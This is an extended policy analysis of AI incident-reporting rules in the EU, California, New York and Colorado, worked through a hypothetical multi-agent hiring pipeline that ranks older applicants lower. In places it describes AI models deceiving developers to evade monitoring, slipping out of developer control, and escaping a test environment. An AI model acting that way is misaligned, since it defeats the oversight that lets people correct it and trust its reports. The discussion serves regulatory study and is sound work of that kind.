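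By Tuesday 10 October, Integrator has found the same pattern at a customer in Germany and another in Ireland. This may make the incident a widespread infringement, because one definition in Article 3(61) covers concurrent breaches with common features by the same operator in at least three member states. If so, the reporting deadline drops from 15 days to two, and Integrator has to report to all three national authorities by Thursday.

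The European Commission counts any act or omission with a causal relation to the system, which would include Integrator's choice of what to forward. That answers the objection Integrator might raise that there were three operators because its customers rejected the applicants. Integrator would have a stronger objection in the requirement that the breach harm a collective interest. The Commission's examples are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, which don't closely resemble equal treatment in payroll departments. But it describes a collective interest simply as one that a group of people shares, and older applicants do share an interest in fair rankings. Since a report is not an admission of fault, Integrator would be wise to send it.

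The cause becomes clearer on Wednesday 11 October. Applicants with early dates still rank about 14 places lower with an earlier version of Modelmaker's model, but the drop disappears when the column of dates is removed. Ranker points out that its instructions tell customers to leave out the column unless a job requires recent training. That would put the fault in how Integrator joined the parts. Integrator could reply that an agent for ranking people should not count a diploma from 1990 against an applicant.

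Both systems meet the Commission's causal test, because the older applicants would have kept their places if Integrator had left out the dates or if Ranker's agent had ignored them. Ranker could still argue that it has nothing to report because Integrator used the agent wrongly. That argument would fail if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and forwarding a complete table seems an easy mistake to foresee.

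The Spanish authority must take appropriate measures by Friday 13 October, seven days after Integrator's first report. It may have to act on little more than that report, because Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report.

### Who holds the logs

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the Act, which the Omnibus did not change, require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs that they control. They must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

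| Company | What its records could show | Minimum retention under these rules | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Ages, shortlists and rejection emails | Six months for logs it controls | How the product ranked anyone |
| Integrator | Prompts, tables and ranked lists | Six months | How Ranker's agent reached its scores |
| Ranker | Scores and versions of its agent | Six months, because its own agent is high-risk | The CVs and the rejections |
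| Parser | CVs and the tables made from them | None if its agent is exempt | The ranking |
| Modelmaker | Requests to its model and model versions | None | What happened between requests |

Six months is a short time to keep logs when the harm is discrimination. The pattern shows up only after many decisions, and Employer needed nine months of vacancies to see it. If everyone kept logs for exactly six months, the records from January to the beginning of April would be gone by 2 October. If applications arrived evenly, that is about a third of them. Each day after that, another day of records would be lost until somebody switched off the automatic deletion. Keeping everything for years would make the investigation easier, but it would also mean storing the CVs of thousands of unsuccessful applicants.

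Under Article 73(6), the provider must also inform the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission would count software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations to consider. Integrator doesn't need the authorities' permission, so it doesn't have to leave a harmful product running. It could report on Friday morning and remove the column of dates that afternoon.

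Suppliers can change the evidence more easily. Ranker might release a routine update on Saturday night that makes its agent less sensitive to old diplomas. Article 73(6) would bind Ranker only in an investigation of its own incident, and if Integrator hasn't told Ranker about the problem, Ranker doesn't know there is anything to preserve. Modelmaker could also retire an old model version without knowing it was evidence. By the time the authority asks for a demonstration, nobody may be able to reproduce the rankings. The written agreement between Integrator and each supplier could prevent this by letting Integrator request a freeze on changes and naming a contact who answers at weekends.

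### National authorities and the AI Office

Integrator reported to national authorities because it and Modelmaker are independent companies. The AI Office supervises the system instead when the model and the system come from the same company or group. The European Union says this keeps supervision coherent, because the Commission already supervises the models. The AI Office also supervises systems that are, or are built into, an online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as "very large" under the Digital Services Act.

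| Hiring product | Who supervises the provider and receives its reports |
|---|---|
| Integrator's product, with Modelmaker's model | National authorities |
| Modelmaker's own hiring product, with its own model | AI Office |
| Integrator's product after Modelmaker has bought Integrator | AI Office |
| A hiring tool inside a designated very large platform | AI Office, whoever made the model |

LinkedIn is a designated platform, so the AI Office would supervise its hiring assistant if the assistant counts as part of the platform. In the third row, a share purchase changes the supervisor but not the software or its risks.

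The rule for shared providers has exceptions, under which national authorities remain responsible for certain systems. These exceptions cover AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. None would normally apply to a hiring product.

The rule is also hard to apply to a product with several models. Suppose Modelmaker sells a hiring product with its own model as the orchestrator, and buys in Ranker's agent, which runs on a competitor's model. The product is based on the competitor's model as much as on Modelmaker's. Elon Musk's announcement that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude suggests that such mixtures will be common, even at companies with their own models. The European Parliament and Council wrote the rule for a system and "the model", and didn't explain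 how it applies when there are two.

Deployers stay under national supervision unless they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider, so a single incident can be reported to two authorities. If Employer had bought Modelmaker's own product, Employer would notify the Spanish authority and Modelmaker would report to the AI Office. The AI Office would have to pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where Modelmaker or its legal representative is based, say Ireland. The rule doesn't mention the country where the applicants were rejected.

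The Commission should still receive both accounts, because national authorities must notify it of every serious incident and the AI Office is part of it. The Spanish authority is in a worse position. It can ask the AI Office to assess the matter if it has good reason to suspect an infringement, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. By then, four more months of logs may have passed their minimum retention period.

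The AI Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary. An order in the first week would protect Modelmaker's logs, but might not protect those of an outside supplier such as Ranker, which the Office doesn't otherwise supervise.

### Incidents that the rules can miss

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so whether a company must report an error can depend on what counts as the system. Suppose Parser's agent leaves out every job that ended before 2000. Recruitment agencies that use the agent to fill a searchable database would overlook experienced applicants, but Parser would not have to report the error, because its agent is exempt in that use. Inside Integrator's product, the same error could be a serious incident. An authority could argue that the harm shows Parser's agent never qualified for the exemption, but it would first have to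 learn of the harm without a report from Parser.

A supplier may discover a fault before anyone else but, because of its role, have no duty to report it. If Parser notices the missing jobs in its own tests, it can correct the agent and say nothing. Integrator would never learn that months of its rankings were wrong, unless their agreement requires Parser to disclose such faults. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that developers of the most powerful models do have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and that OpenAI informed the office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026.

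Roles can be uncertain even among the companies that do have duties. If Integrator's assessment had not covered automatic rejections, Employer would probably have become the provider when it connected the email tool. Employer would then have had to file the report itself, but it might have emailed Integrator and considered its duty done. Integrator could have correctly answered that it was no longer the provider of that system. The 15-day deadline would have kept running while they argued. The simplest precaution is for both to report, since an unnecessary report does much less harm than a missing one.

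Some failures are too small for any one company to notice. Suppose Ranker's agent lowers older applicants' chances of being shortlisted from 17% to 13%. An employer with 100 older applicants would shortlist about 13 instead of 17. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, because the standard deviation is nearly four. Across thirty such employers, about 120 fewer older applicants would be shortlisted, and the standard deviation would be only about 21. The pattern would be clear, but only to someone with all thirty sets of results.

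The main problem here is a lack of evidence. Ranker is the company best placed to combine the results, and as the provider of a high-risk system it has to monitor its agent after sale. But it doesn't receive the applicants' ages or learn who was rejected. If its customers sent the year each applicant qualified, Ranker could use that as a rough substitute for age.

The choice of unit makes the problem worse. If the thirty employers use thirty different products that contain Ranker's agent, each provider sees one small difference at one customer and could reasonably conclude that it is not an infringement on a large scale. The two-day deadline for widespread infringements might never start, because no provider would know that the same thing was happening in three countries.

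Even when companies report, the authorities may not realize that the reports are related. The October incident could produce a notification from Employer, reports from Integrator to three countries and another from Ranker. One of Integrator's competitors might report the same fault under the name of its own product. Data protection or cybersecurity law could require further reports if the event exposed applicants' data. The Commission has left the overlap with those laws for later.

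This gap arises because the European Commission's form is organised by product. It has fields for the product's name, software version, serial number and batch number, but none for the underlying model or the suppliers of components. It also has a field for an "EU Database registration id", which the database will presumably have to assign. Another field records the law under which a company has already reported the incident, so it wouldn't necessarily connect Integrator's report with Ranker's.

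Another field is for the number of users affected. Integrator's users are employers, so after its first report on Friday the correct number might be one, even though 400 older applicants had gone through the ranking.

Since the form is still a draft, the Commission could add fields for affected people, built-in models and agents, and the reference numbers of related reports. An authority could then search for every report that named Ranker's agent. It would still miss a shared model if Integrator didn't know which model Ranker's agent ran on.

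## Incident reports owed by model developers and software makers

Integrator has to report serious incidents because it is the provider of a high-risk AI system. Modelmaker sells only a model and the agent library's developers sell nothing, yet a fault in either part could cause harm through many products at once. Other laws impose reporting duties for models or software products, and some of these laws already apply.

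### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that hasn't signed must show another way that it complies with the article. For signatories, the time limit runs from when they become aware that their model was involved in an incident.

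| Harm | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

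Apart from the five-day limit for security breaches, these deadlines closely follow those for high-risk systems. The harms are also similar, because the definition in Article 3(49) applies in both cases. That definition refers to AI systems, so a model can be involved in most of these incidents only once somebody has built it into a system.

Suppose Integrator's investigation in October 2028 had found that Modelmaker's model was sending Ranker's agent instructions to prefer recent graduates. If the model has systemic risk, Modelmaker would have had 15 days to report this after learning of it, but it might never have learned of it. Under the Code, signatories should make it easy for downstream companies to report problems to them. The Code can't make Integrator report, but the written agreement between the two companies could. If five integrators reported the same behaviour, Modelmaker would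 see a pattern that none of them could see alone.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 operations. The law, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" in almost the same words the EU uses for an AI system. Integrator's whole pipeline could arguably meet that definition. But nobody trained the pipeline as a whole on a broad data set, so it isn't a frontier model, and applying SB 53 doesn't require counting the systems in it.

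A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

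Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Unfair rankings in a hiring product fall far short of this definition. The Act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so a fault in Integrator's scaffold would not become Modelmaker's incident merely because the scaffold called Modelmaker's model.

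New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table's New York column uses the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

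| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Frontier models, with no limit to California | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did |
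| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Normal recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both states keep the reports confidential but publish anonymised summaries. Members of the public can also file reports, so Integrator could report a dangerous model to California even though it has no duty to.

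Frontier developers of any size must report incidents. Other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's penalty provision for failing to report, which sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also refers only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a small developer that failed to report.

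Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with New York every two years, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. The statement covers the company, its owners and its contacts, so a reader could learn that Modelmaker develops a frontier model but not which products use it.

### State laws under federal pressure

California doesn't appear to have amended SB 53 in 2026, and other states are copying it. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill in July that mirrors the California and New York laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

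Congress could override all of them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Nothing suggests that either draft had become law by early December 2026.

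The Trump administration also opposes separate state rules. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some of these laws may face a challenge under Executive Order 14365, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act already allow for a federal reporting rule. If a state designates a federal rule as equivalent or stricter, a developer can follow it instead of the state's rule. New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy of each report when it files the report with the federal authorities.

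### Models below the threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, but measured by training compute, none of them is a "frontier model" under California's law.

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because "most" suggests that at least one model used more. But a developer has to report only incidents that concern its frontier models. SB 53 encourages reports about other general-purpose models but doesn't require them. If a Claude model below the threshold deceived Anthropic to get around its monitoring, Anthropic could lawfully choose not to report it to California, even if it would have to report the same conduct by a larger Claude model.

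The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 training operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would normally fall under Article 55. Its developer might have to report an incident to EU authorities but not to California's.

SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, says Anthropic's figure already includes training after the original run. If so, later training does not account for the missing operations.

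Counting later training does mean that a model can cross the threshold after release. Suppose Modelmaker develops its model in these steps:

| Step | Operations added | Running total | Frontier model in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Further training for an update | 1 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

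Only incidents involving the updated version would be reportable. If Modelmaker then trained a better model from scratch with 6 × 10^25 operations, the law would not cover the new model, though it would still cover the older, weaker one.

The count is harder to apply when two companies do the training. Suppose one publishes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computing power "the person has used", and neither company used more than 10^26. Neither would be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to report the model's incidents under SB 53.

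California could avoid this by counting the first company's computing operations toward the second's total. But then even brief fine-tuning of a large enough open-weight model would make Ranker a frontier developer. That would conflict with the legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, so the narrower reading, which counts only a company's own operations, seems better despite the gap. Under the EU's one-third rule for modified models, the second company at least has a numerical threshold to check against.

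Some kinds of computation may not count at all. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says developers now rely heavily on synthetic training data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. When the EU drafted the AI Act, the original training run made up 90–99% of training compute, so leaving out the rest mattered less. SB 53 does not mention distillation. If Modelmaker used a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to help train a smaller one with 10^25, the law would probably not cover the smaller model, even though some of its ability came from a model the law does cover.

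Critics of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, had warned that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators still made SB 53 harder to adjust. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, they responded to opponents' concerns by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation.

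The obvious fix is to lower the threshold. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish says that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. He also said that relying on 10^26 had left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. The recommendation deserves some weight because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold would bring in more of its models than of theirs.

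A lower threshold would bring in many other companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. The forecast may be too high if outsiders have overestimated other developers' compute as they did Anthropic's. But an incident rule puts little burden on a developer that has no incidents.

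By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. A compute threshold is easy for developers to apply in advance but much harder for outsiders to check. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known which of its models were below 10^26, and Kaplan's statement still doesn't include a figure for each model.

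### Exploited flaws in software products

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the unit is a product with digital elements, whether or not it contains AI. The Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, 15 months before most of the Act applies. The duty to report falls on manufacturers, as Ravia and Hammer (2026) make clear in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that "all entities" must now report. Unlike the AI Act's reporting rules for hiring systems, this duty also covers products that were already on the market.

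A manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The law firm Freshfields describes an actively exploited vulnerability as one where reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. A flaw that a friendly researcher finds before anyone has abused it therefore does not qualify. Severe incidents include those that could affect the product's ability to protect sensitive data.

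The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. All reports go through a single online platform to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

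Open-source projects have lighter duties. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says open-source software stewards will report "once applicable", which presumably means from December 2027. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. If only a few volunteers write the agent library, there is no steward and they owe no report.

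### A leak through the shared agent library

In June 2028, an attacker exploits a flaw in the agent library's code for opening attachments. The attacker applies for jobs with a specially built file, and when the library opens it, the program sends other applicants' stored CVs to the attacker. Thirty hiring products, including Integrator's, contain the library.

Integrator finds the evidence in its server logs at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 June and calls Employer in Spain at noon. Integrator supplies an app that Employer installs, so it has a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. A fix is available on Friday 9 June.

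| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | By when | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers | Integrator, to the response team and ENISA | Warning by Tuesday 9 a.m., notification by Thursday 9 a.m., final report on the flaw by 23 June | An exploited flaw in Integrator's product |
| Cyber Resilience Act, stewards | A foundation behind the library, if one exists, through the same platform | Same periods, from when the foundation becomes aware | The flaw in the library |
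| EU data protection law | Employer, to the Spanish data protection authority | Thursday noon | Employer's applicants |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Integrator, to market surveillance authorities | 20 June at the latest, or 7 June if it is a widespread infringement | Integrator's hiring system |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Probably nobody | No deadline | Nothing, because the model did not cause the leak |
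| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody | No deadline | Nothing, because this is not a critical safety incident |

Under data protection law, if Employer decides what happens to the applications and Integrator handles them on its behalf, Integrator must tell Employer about the breach without undue delay. Employer then has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the authority. If the breach puts applicants at high risk, Employer must also tell them.

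The report on the high-risk system is the least certain. A leak of thousands of CVs could infringe data protection rights on a large scale, and the library is a component of Integrator's system. But Integrator might treat the leak as an ordinary security breach and never consider whether it is also a serious incident under the AI Act. The two laws require Integrator to report to different authorities.

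Suppose that each of the thirty products has 40 employers as customers, and that ten of the products run entirely through a website and so probably don't count as products under the Cyber Resilience Act. If everyone discovers the leak, the authorities could receive 20 manufacturers' reports, 30 reports about high-risk systems and 1,200 data breach notifications. One version of one library connects them all, and most of the employers have never heard of it.

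The manufacturers' reports are the most likely to reveal the connection, because they describe the flaw itself and all reach ENISA. A specialist who read two of them might recognise the same faulty code. But the reports wouldn't cover the ten website products. Reports would also be missing from any manufacturer that hadn't looked at its logs, because its deadlines start only when it becomes aware of the attack. If only Integrator notices the attack, ENISA gets a report on one product and has no list of the other twenty-nine.

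The national team that receives Integrator's report normally shares it with teams in other countries where the product is available. According to the European Commission, a team can delay sharing it on cybersecurity grounds in exceptional circumstances. Delaying until Friday might be sensible here, since the details would help anyone trying to attack the other products. But it would also leave those products' customers exposed for longer.

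From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, even an open-source one, to tell whoever maintains it. This notice may be more useful than any report to an authority, because the library's maintainers could then publish a fix and a warning. The warning would reach companies that no regulator knows about, including employers that built their own pipelines, as long as somebody there reads the library's announcements.

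Even then, nobody would piece together how the breaches had affected applicants across the different products. If the payroll clerk had applied to five employers that used three of the affected products, she could receive five letters about five breaches without learning that they had the same cause. And if the attacker had also altered the stored applications, the security team fixing the library would have no particular reason to check the rankings. Integrator and the providers of the other twenty-nine products would have to do that. No reporting rule requires ENISA to tell the market surveillance authorities which products to ask about.

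## Proposals to regulate a different unit

In the June 2028 leak example, one flaw in one library could lead to 1,250 reports, because each law starts from a different object, such as an AI system, a software product or a data breach. Some scholars think regulators shouldn't start from technical objects at all, and some American states have already stopped doing so for automated decisions.

### The case against artifacts

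Gardhouse and colleagues call the AI Act "artifact-centric". In their view, it regulates models and systems as separate technical objects, on the assumption that people can identify each object's risks, trace them to a company and reduce them. But an agent's risks also depend on where it runs, which tools it can use and what permissions it has. The Act mostly bases a system's risk category on the use intended before sale, and a model's on its training compute. If an agent later gets a new tool, the risk can rise while the legal duties stay the same.

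Suppose an AI office assistant books meeting rooms, and a manager connects it to the company's bank account so it can pay invoices. The assistant is now much more dangerous, but paying invoices is not on the Annex III list, so the high-risk rules still don't apply.

The argument is weaker for the hiring pipeline. Integrator's product is high-risk from the start because of what it does, and Employer's email tool probably counts as a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent's risk category depends on its field of use, not its architecture. The same kind of language model with tools is high-risk when it screens CVs but is subject only to transparency duties when it summarises meeting notes. The Act's risk categories therefore already depend on more than the artifact, while the conformity assessment, the register entry and the incident report are more closely tied to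 it.

Gardhouse and colleagues want rules on agents to focus more on the tools, permissions and interfaces around them. They also want lawmakers to make more use of the laws that already govern those surroundings, such as contract law, tort law and financial regulation. For the office assistant, that could mean a limit on automated payments that applies whether or not AI is involved. They leave the details to future work.

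They also suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information the Act already collects. This would help with the "many hands" problem without requiring a new unit of regulation.

### Regulating the decision

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 and replaced it before it applied. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It attaches duties to "consequential decisions" made from 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

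The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about people's access to things like jobs, housing, loans and health care. With some exceptions, such as databases and spell-checkers, it applies to any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist such a decision. The technology doesn't have to infer anything, so a scoring engine with fixed rules can qualify as well as a trained model. This means nobody has to distinguish a model from a system to apply the bill.

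The technology must also "materially influence" the decision, a phrase the European Commission uses too. Colorado's statute says this means the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The definition excludes clerical uses.

Suppose the payroll clerk applies for a job in Colorado in 2027. The employer must give notice that it uses the technology. If it rejects her, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it, and to explain how she can find out the product's name, version and developer and where her data came from. She can then ask the employer to correct any incorrect data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, to have a human with the authority to change the decision reconsider it.

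The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would also require Employer to state the main reasons for the rejection and, if one of them was an inference, to identify the data behind it. An explanation such as "We ranked you lower because of a four-year gap between two jobs" would be enough to expose Parser's mistake, because the clerk is the one person who knows there was no gap. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, so someone has to classify the system first.

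Colorado still has to decide which companies count as developers, and Integrator and Ranker both do. Companies that make a component intended or contracted for this kind of technology also count, so Parser probably would if it knowingly supplied Integrator. The law excludes companies that didn't know someone had integrated their component, so whoever wrote the agent library has no duties. If Employer built the pipeline for its own use, it would have a deployer's duties in Colorado but not a developer's, while in the EU it would need a conformity assessment.

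The August draft uses the term "midstream developer" for a company that builds other companies' covered technology into its own product. If its customer configures that product further, the midstream developer must make reasonable efforts to obtain the suppliers' documentation and pass it on. The Department's example, a company that builds an application on third-party language models, closely resembles Integrator.

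These rules may still change. The department published another draft on 6 October, and the US Chamber of Commerce responded that several provisions go beyond the statute. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The law requires final rules by 1 January (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*), but they do not appear to have been published by early December.

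California's rules start on the same day but cover fewer companies and fewer decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds:

- annual revenue of about $28 million;
- personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year;
- more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

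The technology must also "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means the business uses the technology's output without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The employer's email tool rejects fifty applicants before anyone has read their applications, so California's rules cover those fifty decisions. They may not cover the decisions about the ten applicants who reach the recruiter, if the recruiter does more than read the summaries. The rules can therefore apply to the pipeline for only some of the applicants to the same vacancy. The difference comes from the email tool, which is not an AI system under EU law.

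Businesses covered by California's rules must normally let people opt out or appeal to a human. The rules make an exception for technology used solely to assess applicants' ability to do a job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer would probably rely on this exception. The clerk could reply that a product that reports employment gaps that don't exist doesn't work for that purpose.

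The main weakness of Colorado's law is that it mostly deals with one person at a time, after the harm. Suppose the older applicants from the October 2028 example each received a letter saying their qualifications were out of date. Each letter might look reasonable, and nobody would have to compare them. The 2024 law it replaced would have required annual impact assessments and notifying the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law requires no incident reports and creates no register. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for this in the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

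A defender of decision-based rules could answer that Colorado chose these limits and that the unit doesn't require them. The legislature could, for instance, make employers report rejection rates by age group. Colorado is also stricter than the EU on some points. Companies must keep the records that show their compliance for at least three years, while the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. (Colorado's records needn't include every prompt and table, though.)

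The law also makes it easier to divide responsibility. If the older applicants sued for discrimination, the court would allocate fault among developers and deployers according to what each had done, without first deciding how many systems there were. A developer would be liable only for uses it had intended or contracted for, and it generally couldn't pass liability for its own conduct to a deployer by contract.

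Decision-based rules still require some counting. If the clerk asks for the name and version of the technology, Employer could answer "Integrator 1.0" without mentioning Parser. The August draft would reduce this problem by requiring employers to describe the role of other automated systems in the decision. A bigger gap is that decision-based rules miss many harmful things an agent can do, such as deleting a database, because they are not decisions about a person.

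### Regulating the action

Nannini and colleagues' inventory of an agent's external actions would include the deletion of the database. They say the laws that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the kind of external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They use these factors to sort common agents into nine categories. The recruitment category includes screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews and drafting rejections, and they link it to the high-risk rules and to data protection law on automated decisions.

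They also propose using these categories while an agent is running. Each action would have a place in a hierarchy with four levels:

| Level | Example from the hiring pipeline |
|---|---|
| Domain | Employment |
| Process | Recruitment |
| Decision type | Rejection before interview |
| Action | The email to the payroll clerk |

An action inherits the legal rules and risk level of the categories above it. The software combines these with live information, such as the model's confidence, to determine how much human oversight the action needs. For example, an employer's email tool might send an acknowledgement automatically but hold a rejection until a recruiter approves it. A rule based only on the tool would treat both emails alike.

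This approach focuses on the rejection emails. It is hard to say whether the email tool is part of Integrator's AI system, but the pipeline clearly sends the fifty rejections.

However, an inventory of actions could be endless, because an agent that can browse the web and run code can do nearly anything a person can do at a computer. Integrator's list might also be out of date as soon as Employer connected another tool.

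The best answer is to list permissions instead of every possible action, and to enforce them outside the model. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that should have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Integrator's scaffold could block any tool that isn't in the inventory. Employer would then have to add the email tool to the inventory and classify what it does before the tool could send anything. This seems to me one of the more practical ideas here, because Integrator could do it now without waiting for a legislature.

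It would still miss some errors. Reading a CV, filling in a table and sorting a list all look harmless. The rejection is the first action that directly affects the clerk, and the error happened three steps earlier. A recruiter who has to approve the rejection email will catch the error only by opening the CV.

Nannini and colleagues also present the inventory as a way to comply with existing law, so there must still be a provider. If Employer builds the pipeline itself, Employer has to keep the inventory. If several companies run parts of it, they have to agree on who records what.

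### Identifying the agent

When several agents work together, an investigator also needs to know which one took an action. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others can look up. In the hiring pipeline, the clerk's table could carry the identifier of the instance of Parser's agent that made it. Even a temporary sub-agent could have an identifier, although it is not a product and has no provider of its own.

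Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI's actions to the person it acts for. They compare this to the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. "Thick" identity separates AIs from one another as lasting agents with coherent goals. They say an approach from Chan and colleagues could solve the thin problem but not the thick one.

Even thin identity is hard to establish, because people who might be liable have a reason to make their agents hard to trace. Copying a model is also much easier than stealing a person's identity, and identifiers are of little use if agents can make them up. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the home network, the agent that approved the illegal connection gave its name and build number, but nobody admitted to running it.

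They argue that thick identity is necessary because the people who use an agent often can't predict or monitor everything it does. They imagine a legal system in which only Walmart, and never the employee, could be liable when a Walmart employee commits murder. Walmart usually can't foresee the crime, but the employee can choose not to commit it. They think the law should similarly be able to penalise an AI directly when its owner couldn't reasonably have prevented the harm. The argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

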